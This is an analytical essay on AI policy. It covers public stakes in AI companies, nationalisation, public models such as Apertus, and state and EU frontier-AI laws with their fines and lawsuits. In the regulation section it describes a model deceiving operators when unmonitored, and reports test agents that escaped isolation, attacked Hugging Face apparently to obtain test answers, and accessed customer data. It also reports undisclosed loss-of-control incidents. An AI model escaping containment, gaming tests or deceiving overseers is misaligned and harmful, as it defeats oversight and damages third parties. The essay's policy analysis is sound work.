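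Their proposal sets out options for giving the public shares in AI companies, and the Sanders bill has since chosen among them. A company can hand over the same mix of shares that it has already issued, which is simple but would give the public more votes at some companies than at others. It can move its AI business into a separate entity and hand over part of that, which leaves its other businesses untouched but makes it easier to hide profits. Or the law can define a new kind of share with fixed rights, such as a board seat.

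Bearer-Friend and Polcz also ask who should hold the shares. If every citizen received some directly, people would see the benefit, but millions of small shareholders would hardly ever vote together. Bearer-Friend and Polcz favour a public fund with an appointed or elected board, which could use the votes. The choice also determines whether a public stake could affect safety, because shares spread among individual savings accounts would leave company boards much as they are.

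### A vote to cut everyone's dividend

The main objection to all these stakes is that a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to let them grow. Zuckerman suspects that a fund might mostly protect the companies from regulation and competition. Huddleston and DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute warn that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of the government's shares.

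The government already has some of this interest through the corporate income tax. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who compares the 21% tax to a partnership in which the state takes 21% of the profits. On that view, the government receives 21 cents of each extra dollar an AI company earns. If it also owned half the shares, as the Sanders bill proposes, it would have a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of 60.5 cents. The bill would therefore almost triple an existing conflict of interest, while a 5% stake would raise the government's claim to only about 25 cents.

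Suppose the commission has to vote on delaying several new models by six months, and the delay would lower AI share prices by 20% until the models were released. The bill bases payments on the average of the fund's month-end values over the year. If prices stayed down for half the year, the average would drop by 10% and each person's payment by about $100, or roughly $400 for a family of four.

American regulators generally value each death a rule prevents at more than $10 million. At that rate, giving up $100 is worthwhile if the delay lowers each person's risk of death by just one in 100,000, ignoring what people would lose by getting the new models later. Anyone who takes catastrophic risk at all seriously should probably vote for the delay. But families would notice the missing $400 and would never know which deaths the delay had prevented. The commission would also have to publish its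 votes every quarter, so campaigners would know whom to blame.

Even so, the public might be a better owner than the existing shareholders, because spreading ownership widely increases the overlap between the people who profit from AI and the people it could harm. An investor with $10 million in AI shares would lose $2 million, at least temporarily, in return for the same reduction in the risk of death as everyone else. A citizen would lose $100 for that reduction.

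A fund that owned half of every developer would also gain little from one developer winning the race rather than another. In Gan's model, removing the reward for arriving first eliminated most of the extra risk from racing, and a common rule for all developers eliminated the rest. A shared owner that could slow every developer at once might achieve some of that reduction.

The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies, and a simultaneous delay at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably count as coordination. American Action Forum worries that the ban wouldn't work, because government directors with the same goals would vote alike in every boardroom and weaken competition. That is a fair concern for ordinary products, since customers could face higher prices and fewer choices, but weaker competition to build dangerous models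 might be the greatest benefit of a public stake. Congress could exempt safety delays from the ban, which would let the commission secure the same delay at every developer whose board it could persuade.

Another solution is to give the government voting power without a share of the profits. Avi-Yonah thinks a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions, matters more than revenue, because the best reason for public ownership is control over what the companies do. If officials could veto releases at each developer but received no dividends, delaying a release would cost the fund nothing. Citizens would get no cheques either, so the plan might attract fewer supporters. Officials would also need to learn of a dangerous release in time to veto it, which a single share doesn't guarantee.

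### Lessons from oil money

Supporters of an AI fund often cite Norway and Alaska, which both turned oil revenue into public wealth. Zuckerman puts Norway's fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, whereas the Sanders fund would hold about $20,600 per American. Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion and paid every resident $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's summary.

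There is little sign that either fund has changed what companies do. Norway's is the largest shareholder in the European market, yet it owns only a little over 2% of all European shares, spread over thousands of companies. It can refuse to invest in a company or vote against its managers, but it usually needs other shareholders' support to win a vote. In November 2025 it voted against Tesla's pay package for Elon Musk, worth up to $1 trillion, but the package passed easily. Alaska's fund is known for its dividend rather than its votes. Neither fund has tried anything like the Sanders plan, which would give one owner half the votes at every large company in an industry.

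Alaska's experience suggests that officials take a political risk when they vote to lower a dividend that everyone receives. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the state's payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit. Its size became one of the main issues in Alaskan politics, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full amount. The case isn't a close match for AI, because Alaskans were arguing over a budget and not a danger to their lives.

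Norway's handling of its own oil industry is a better test of the conflict of interest than its investments abroad. The state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and taxes oil profits at 78%. It has also taxed carbon emissions from offshore production since 1991, and it created a separate regulator for platform safety in 2004. So a large public share of the profits didn't prevent serious regulation. But Norway has kept issuing drilling licences despite its climate targets. A government with a large stake in AI might likewise accept safety rules that the industry can tolerate but resist proposals to stop building the most profitable models.

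Another difference, DeHaven points out in Leddy's report, is that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because developers built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. That is a reasonable moral argument for sharing the proceeds, but the shares belong to investors, employees and foundations, who would go to court to keep them.

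### Takings and political misuse

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Law professor Ilya Somin, quoted by Huddleston and DeHaven, considers a forced transfer of half a company's stock "a pretty obvious case of confiscation," whatever Congress calls it. If the courts agreed, the government would owe the shares' market value, about $7 trillion, and the plan would fail.

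Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such a lawsuit. They reply that governments have long accepted taxes in forms other than cash, including land and labour. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, which favours their proposal. But a tax that transfers half the votes looks much more like a seizure than one that collects a small stake. A lower rate would be safer in court and would give the commission less power.

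A voluntary stake would avoid most of this legal problem, but it might not be entirely voluntary. A company would negotiate with an administration that buys its products, investigates it and can delay its releases. Huddleston and DeHaven recount that the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands. They argue that the government could have cancelled the contract and chosen another supplier instead.

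If the government had owned half of Anthropic, it might have tried to win that dispute through the company's board. Huddleston and DeHaven also fear that officials could influence what chatbots tell people about politics, or obtain users' private conversations. To prevent such abuse, the Sanders bill would limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners. But the Supreme Court has been weakening protections of this kind since 2020, so the commission might not stay independent.

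Under the bill, the majority party's leaders in each chamber draw up the lists of candidates and have to consult senior members of the opposition only for the five specialist seats, although the bill's summary calls the lists bipartisan. A party that controlled the presidency and both chambers could fill four seats with its own members and the other three with sympathetic independents, so the limit on party membership would provide little protection.

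### Full nationalisation

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made the more radical proposal that the government should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors gave up on them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argued that the two companies might never earn a lasting profit, because a new model is very expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, and Chinese developers give away models that are nearly as good.

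The proposal divides each company in two. Research would move to national laboratories supervised by Congress, like those that worked on nuclear power. Running models for customers would work like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on fees. Schneier and Sanders hope the new bodies would refuse advertising, train only on licensed data and publish more of their work. The new bodies would also save energy by ending duplicate training runs, and would aim to make AI useful to people instead of replacing them.

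Nationalisation would change far more decisions than a public stake could, including what to research. But Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would keep racing, and in Gan's model a race between four developers is as dangerous as one between five. A state laboratory could also race, as the American weapons programme did, and public facilities have broken environmental rules slightly more often than private ones. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to prevent this, but Congress has often wanted to beat a foreign rival too.

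Timing also limits the plan. Shares in a failed company are worth very little, so the government could buy what is left of it cheaply, and the takings clause would hardly matter. But the developers most able to build something dangerous still have money, and investors haven't given up on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Buying OpenAI alone while it is healthy would cost $1.25 trillion, more than six times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends each year on research and development. The government would also have to cover the company's cash burn, which in 2027 would equal about a fifth of that research budget.

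Schneier and Sanders would pay the staff of a nationalised AI company on the civil-service scale and let anyone who objected leave. Many probably would, since most of OpenAI's staff were ready to leave for Microsoft in 2023. A government could offer better terms by copying Los Alamos and other nuclear laboratories, where contractors employ the scientists outside the civil-service system. Some researchers might also accept lower pay for work they believed in. People who want slower development may even welcome the departures, unless the staff all go to a less careful developer.

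Some of them could go abroad, and the Sanders bill tries to keep companies from doing the same. It would treat an AI company that moved its legal home overseas as American if the old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. A company with substantial business in its new country would be exempt.

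These rules apply to companies that move, but not to engineers who resign and start new companies in London or Toronto with new investors. The engineers would still need enormous amounts of computing power, much of which is in the United States, so an exodus would take time. A 5% stake would give few people a reason to leave, but they would have a much stronger reason under a 50% levy that also claimed a matching share for every share a company later gave its staff.

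## AI built by public institutions

A government that dislikes how companies develop AI can build its own instead of buying or nationalising the companies. Public AI means computing power, data, models or services that public bodies build and run for general use. A public developer makes the design decisions itself, whereas a government with shares in OpenAI would gain money or shareholder votes while the company went on designing the product.

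Public AI also differs from releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. Meta and Alibaba have both released weights, but each company chose its own training data, disclosed little about it, and can withhold its next model.

### Four layers

Computing power is the bottom layer of public AI, followed by data, models and the services people use, such as chatbots and translation tools. A country can make one layer public and leave the rest to companies. The private Zurich agency Liip, for example, runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city. One version uses the city's own documents and a public model, but it runs on machines rented from a commercial cloud company.

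The layers of public AI help different people. Free computing time goes mostly to researchers, who may later take what they learn to a company. A public translation service helps an office clerk who knows nothing about AI hardware.

### How Switzerland built Apertus

Switzerland decided to build a language model after the launch of Alps, a supercomputer suited to the task, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The project's founders also wanted to keep control of a technology they expected to become more important. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. In September 2025 they released the model, Apertus, in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

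*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English. Schneier and Sanders praise the project for using licensed data, but the developers' rule was looser. They used openly available web pages unless the site's owner had told AI crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. They treated the absence of such an instruction as consent, even from authors who had never heard of robots.txt. If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the developers also deleted its pages from copies of the web made years earlier.

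The developers used a method called Goldfish to stop the model from reproducing its training texts. The method skips some of the words in each text when it scores the model's predictions. The model reproduced little verbatim, even from passages repeated 128 times in training.

Training the larger model used up to 4,096 of Alps's 10,752 GPUs, about 6 million GPU hours and roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU hour, the computing would have cost about $15 million. The run used 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the threshold for coverage under the Sanders bill.

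The Swiss AI Initiative has 20 million Swiss francs in funding for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. It also started with more than 10 million GPU hours on the Alps supercomputer. Its flagship, Apertus, shares both the money and the machine with other research. In one recent round, the initiative gave out 8.5 million GPU hours for large projects, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* (2026).

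The developers of Apertus published its weights, its training code and the scripts that rebuild its training data. Even so, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the official summary of the latest version's training data a C (54%) for transparency. In that summary, the developers acknowledge using web crawlers but give no details about them.

### How good it is, and who uses it

When Apertus was released, Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared it with other models, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and OLMo 2 from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2 is as open as Apertus and less than half its size.

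| Test (score in %) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Common sense in many languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
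| Harmful requests it went along with (HarmBench; lower is better) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

Apertus did well in multilingual tests and badly in mathematics and programming. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had extra training by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, which Apertus had not yet received. Openness can't be the whole explanation for the weak results, because OLMo, also an open model, beat Apertus at mathematics.

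The model in the last row came from a public developer with no shareholders, yet it went along with about a third of the harmful requests, three times as many as Alibaba's model. The developers decided not to train it to resist users' tricks, reasoning that anyone with the weights could remove such training. They left that protection to whoever runs the model. That is a defensible choice for an open model, but public ownership didn't make this one harder to misuse.

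In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also take in images and audio. Liip put the same 20 questions to two versions of its Zurich chatbot, one using Apertus 1.5 and the other GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in an OpenAI family released that month. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports 12 ties, 6 wins for Luna and 2 for Apertus. Apertus cost about four times as much per token, so Liip gave it only half as much source text. The two versions also used different search software, which probably explains some of Apertus's mistakes. When asked for the mayor's name, for instance, Apertus replied that its documents didn't contain it.

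The gap with the best commercial models is far wider. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, said the model's first version was about two years behind the leading American models when it came out.

People do use Apertus, though. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and over a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is switching to Apertus to translate administrative documents, and the biggest beneficiary is its migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages. In Basel, the news site Bajour uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Liip, however, had not yet used it in any client's project.

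The next full version of Apertus is due in 2027. *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (Netzwoche, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Swiss privacy company Proton agreed to give the Apertus team feedback volunteered by users of its AI assistant. A university has almost no such data of its own, unlike companies with millions of customers. But user ratings pushed GPT-4o towards flattery, so the Swiss team could repeat OpenAI's mistake even without a profit motive.

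### Programmes in other countries

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computers, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 with help from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). Mann Bruch (2026) reports that in September the National Science Foundation awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre. The money pays for coordination, training and a web portal, while the partners supply the machines. In 2023, a federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the programme. NAIRR can hardly serve as a check on AI companies while it depends on their gifts.

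California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by January 2027. The law did not pay for any computers, and even the planning depended on the legislature providing money.

The European Union wants up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, more than nine times as many as Alps. Private companies would provide about two-thirds of the €20 billion and rent much of the capacity, so the gigafactories would be closer to subsidised data centres than to a public laboratory.

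Spain, like Switzerland, trains its own models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built the ALIA and Salamandra families for Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and other European languages. Its computer, MareNostrum 5, cost about €200 million to buy and run. The EU paid half, and researchers in every science use it. In the Swiss tests, the 7-billion-parameter Salamandra scored 52.4% on general knowledge, compared with 60.9% for the smaller Apertus model.

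Singapore spends less on training by adapting other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages. Its SEA-LION project is part of a national programme that began in 2023 with 70 million Singapore dollars. One version is based on Apertus because the researchers wanted to know exactly what data it had been trained on. This gives Singapore a useful model cheaply, but the approach depends on other developers continuing to release good ones.

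### The spending gap

The Swiss grant is 5 million francs a year, or about $6 million. If researchers also receive 10 million GPU hours a year, worth $25 million at the rental price above, the yearly budget is about $31 million.

OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026, excluding stock-based pay, were about $20.9 billion, or $84 billion a year at that rate. If 60% of that goes on computing, the company spends about $50 billion a year on it, which is about 1,600 times the whole Swiss budget.

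| Public programme | Money | Approximate yearly average | Ratio to OpenAI's computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | $7 million | 1 to 7,000 |
| Singapore's language models | S$70 million over two years | $27 million | 1 to 1,900 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 20 million francs over four years, plus computing time | $31 million | 1 to 1,600 |
| Spain's MareNostrum 5 | €200 million, assumed over five years | $46 million | 1 to 1,100 |
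| EU gigafactories, public third only | €6.7 billion, assumed over five years | $1.5 billion | 1 to 30 |

My rounding barely affects the ratios, but the 60% figure affects them a lot. If computing were only 30% of OpenAI's costs, every gap would be half as wide, though the first four would still be very large.

### A CERN for AI

Some people hope to close the gap by pooling countries' money. Their model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that twelve European states founded near Geneva in 1954. Members pay according to national income, and its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. The proposals that borrow its name differ a great deal:

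- An open research centre would give academics the large machines that only companies can now afford. The European research network CLAIRE has campaigned for one since 2018.
- A European developer would try to catch up with the American companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, or about a quarter of what OpenAI would spend on computing in three years at the rate above.
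- A safety laboratory would give researchers computing power and access to companies' models. Ho and colleagues (2023) considered this in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*.
- An exclusive laboratory would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed it under the name MAGIC, with a ban on such work everywhere else.

Progress so far is modest. In November 2025 the European Commission started RAISE, a €107 million pilot that pools resources for AI in science. Its funding is less than 0.5% of the think tank's estimate.

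Critics doubt that the analogy holds. Physicists can share everything they learn because being first to learn about the Higgs boson gives no country a military or commercial advantage. A lab that published how to build the most capable AI would help criminals and hostile states as well as academics. CERN is also slow. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and it started up in 2008, whereas an AI model can be out of date within a year.

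The safety laboratory avoids some of these problems, but Ho and colleagues warn that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and that companies might refuse it access to their models. MAGIC is the only version that would end the race, because its competitors would be banned. It is also the hardest to create, since the United States and China would both have to accept the ban and trust inspectors to detect cheating. If they did, whoever controlled MAGIC would hold extraordinary power.

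### What a public option could change

Supporters of public AI often say that a public option would discipline private companies. It could do this by competing with them, setting a standard of openness, doing research they neglect, or giving customers another provider. The spending gap weakens some of these mechanisms much more than others.

**Competition.** A public rival can force a company to lower its price or improve its terms only if customers consider the two products close substitutes. Apertus won in Ticino, where confidentiality and Italian matter more than programming skill, but it would lose for most work, and at 1 to 1,600 it has little chance of catching up. It also isn't cheaper, though OpenAI's low prices may partly reflect its investors' willingness to cover losses, which a public laboratory can't match for long. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's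 announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

**Openness.** If a few universities with a small budget can honour opt-outs years after the fact and publish their training recipe, a company worth more than a trillion dollars can't claim that doing so is too difficult. It can still object that openness makes models weaker. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that it does, because truly open developers have to do without some data. Fan and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on Apertus, found that small models that respected opt-outs lost almost no general knowledge, but lost some in specialised fields such as medicine. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy that Apertus doesn't remove, so its example will change their behaviour only if a regulator or a large customer demands the same from them.

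Companies have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can use for free, a problem that Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues analyse in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public laboratory can do this research because it doesn't need to recover the cost. Apertus also allows research that closed models don't. A scientist who wants to know where Apertus picked up a dangerous skill can search its training data, remove the suspect texts and retrain a small version.

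The gap limits which questions such a laboratory can answer. If deception of overseers appears only in the most capable models, researchers won't find it in a model two years behind. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research requires advanced capabilities or produces them. For this work, access to companies' models is more useful than another supercomputer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests frontier models without training its own.

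A public model gives a hospital a fallback if its supplier doubles the price, goes bankrupt or falls out with a government. The fallback only has to be good enough and ready to run. CSCS (2026) has opened a service that runs Apertus for Swiss academics, and Public AI (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026) hosts it for users elsewhere.

Capacity would be a problem in an emergency. In the developers' instructions, the larger model runs on four GPUs, so all of Alps could run 2,688 copies. If each copy handled 50 conversations at once, the machine could handle about 134,000. That might be enough for the country's public offices, though not for nine million residents, and scientists would have to stop using the computer for everything else. A government that wanted a real fallback would need to pay for spare machines in advance, which is much cheaper than competing to train the best model.

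These benefits could also outlast a change of government. Parliament can stop funding Apertus after 2028, but it can't recall four million downloads, and the licence lets anyone keep using and changing the model. The updates would stop, though, and a model soon loses its value without them.

### Behind and ignored, or level and racing?

Sceptics argue that a public AI laboratory would either lag behind the companies, in which case customers would ignore it and nothing would change, or catch up and become one more competitor in a dangerous race.

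A public model that lags behind the frontier can still serve as an example of openness, a fallback and a research tool. Ticino's translators and Singapore's researchers chose a model that was well behind, for reasons unrelated to the frontier. But the most dangerous decisions remain with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Swiss model that translates residence permits well gives them no reason to delay a risky release.

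A public laboratory could also increase the danger by adding another competitor to the race. In Gan's model, a fourth developer raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. That result assumes the newcomer wants to be first as badly as the others do, and a public laboratory might not. Yet the ministers who paid tens of billions for it would probably expect to win something, and governments can race without seeking profit, as one did to make plutonium. Publishing the laboratory's discoveries wouldn't solve the problem unless every other developer did the same, because otherwise it would be helping its rivals.

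A public frontier laboratory therefore makes sense for safety mainly if it replaces the private ones, as MAGIC would, or if every developer has to obey the same limits. Otherwise, a government would do better to stay behind the frontier on purpose. For a small fraction of the cost of competing there, it could fund open models for public services, spare capacity and safety research.

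## Regulation, liability and insurance

A government can change how companies develop AI without owning or building a model itself. It can pass a law that binds every developer selling in its territory, whatever their founders, trustees or shareholders prefer. Such a law can require developers to disclose what they do, meet a minimum level of safety, get permission before a release, or pay for harm afterwards.

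### Four kinds of rule

Suppose tests suggest that a new model may deceive its operators when it detects no monitoring. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish the results but still allows it to release the model. The rule affects the release only if customers, investors or journalists read the results and react.

A minimum-safety rule specifies what a developer has to do, and it can affect decisions made long before release. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely before starting to train it.

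Under licensing, a developer must persuade a regulator that its model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must with their drugs. If a product's safety is in doubt, it stays off the market, whereas under a disclosure rule it would usually go on sale.

Liability applies after someone has suffered harm. It leaves every decision with the developer, who should take more care if a careless release could mean paying large damages. Courts don't need to know in advance which precautions work. But this works only if the victim can prove what caused the harm and the developer can pay.

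### The laws in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers, and all three rely mostly on disclosure. The oldest, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

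Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards in a framework, and the state can punish it for violating that framework. The developer can also change the framework, even to allow a release that the old version forbade, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
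| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500m revenue | The same | The same | Any developer offering a model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
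| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | The European Commission can test models itself |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audits as the most significant difference between the states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees the developer's unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a statement identifying itself and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in Illinois. This is registration rather than licensing, since the state doesn't judge whether the model is safe.

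The EU goes further than the states by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, not just describe how they approach them. The Act also sets separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The delay mostly affects efforts to make AI humane, because the postponed duties protect people such as job applicants and borrowers. The duties for the most capable models remain in place.

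The United States has no comparable federal law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to take control of AI regulation away from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). But a president can't override a state law by order. Only Congress or a court can do that, which is called pre-emption. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act barely a week later, Illinois followed in July 2026, and all three laws still stood in early December 2026.

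Federal testing of new models began as a voluntary scheme. According to X-Risk Daily, a news digest, five developers had agreed by May 2026 to let a Commerce Department centre examine models before release, and the centre had completed 40 evaluations. That month Trump cancelled a planned order on testing. The draft had ruled out compulsory licensing, but X-Risk Daily reports that David Sacks warned him a later administration could make the tests mandatory. Yet in July the White House had a say in when OpenAI released its models. This came close to licensing, but no statute set the standard or gave a refused company an appeal.

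### Ten minutes of revenue

A developer with $50 billion of yearly revenue, about OpenAI's rate at the end of November 2026, takes in roughly $95,000 a minute.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| Repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| Repeat violation under New York's original law | $30 million | 5 hours |
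| EU, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| EU, banned uses of AI | $3.5 billion | 26 days |

New York's legislature originally set fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendments described in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) reduced them. The governor had pushed for the reduction, and New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest". The EU's highest rate, 7% of revenue, applies to banned practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour, so a frontier developer is more likely to face the 3% rate.

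Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule. A $1 million fine gives a company good reason to write an honest risk summary, which might take a few employees a month. But it gives the company little reason to publish results that would delay a launch, even though the public most needs to see those results.

On the earlier assumptions, a six-month delay would cost OpenAI about $4 billion in revenue. Even if the state caught every offender, a fine below $4 billion would leave the company better off releasing early. If the state caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. The EU's maximum fine is less than a fifth of that. The European Commission's power to order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market is a stronger threat.

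### Signs of changed behaviour

These laws appear to have created few, if any, new safety practices. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before any of the state laws took effect. The laws may keep companies from quietly abandoning their frameworks, but they haven't been in force long enough to tell.

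A large developer may not have complied with California's AI safety law, according to a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then released new models without them. If a court agreed, the fine would be at most $1 million per violation.

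SB 53 had its first big test in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The state decided the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

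The law's definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents got into five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI announced the attack anyway, tightened its test environments, and asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. It did this before the state announced an investigation in September. Public embarrassment probably contributed more to the change than SB 53 did.

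### The states go to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights a community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

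According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the investigation revealed more incidents than the disclosure law had.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each undisclosed incident once for both defendants, the total would be about $265,000, or less than three minutes of revenue. But a court can also count each misleading communication as a separate violation, as a judge did before California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants.

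The state's other demands could matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company works, which would in effect set a minimum safety rule for one developer. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, because lawyers at Google and Anthropic would certainly read an order against OpenAI, but it wouldn't bind their companies.

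Earlier suits concern ordinary users. Florida filed the first in June 2026, naming Sam Altman personally and making ten claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Boone counts at least eight states that accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults with a chatbot that only pretends to be compassionate. If the states win, chatbot flattery could become expensive for OpenAI, even though users reward it.

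Individuals can sue too, under ordinary negligence or product-liability law, but the new state laws don't help them much. New York's RAISE Act creates no right for victims to sue and leaves developers free to blame someone else for the harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). In California and Illinois, too, only the attorney general can collect the new penalties. A fraud victim would still have to find out which model the swindler used and convince a court that its developer was partly responsible.

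### Damage larger than the company

Even a perfect legal system can't collect more than a company has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it could cause. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who has since joined OpenAI. In the example, a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Ball argues that since the attack would bankrupt Anthropic anyway, the company has "little incentive" to spend money now on preventing it.

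Baker replies that the incentive is too small but far from zero. Much of a company's value consists of reputation and expected profits, which would vanish in a disaster, so Baker assumes that Anthropic could lose at most $400 billion. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, society's expected loss is $500 million, while the company's is $40 million. The company therefore ignores $460 million of the expected loss it creates.

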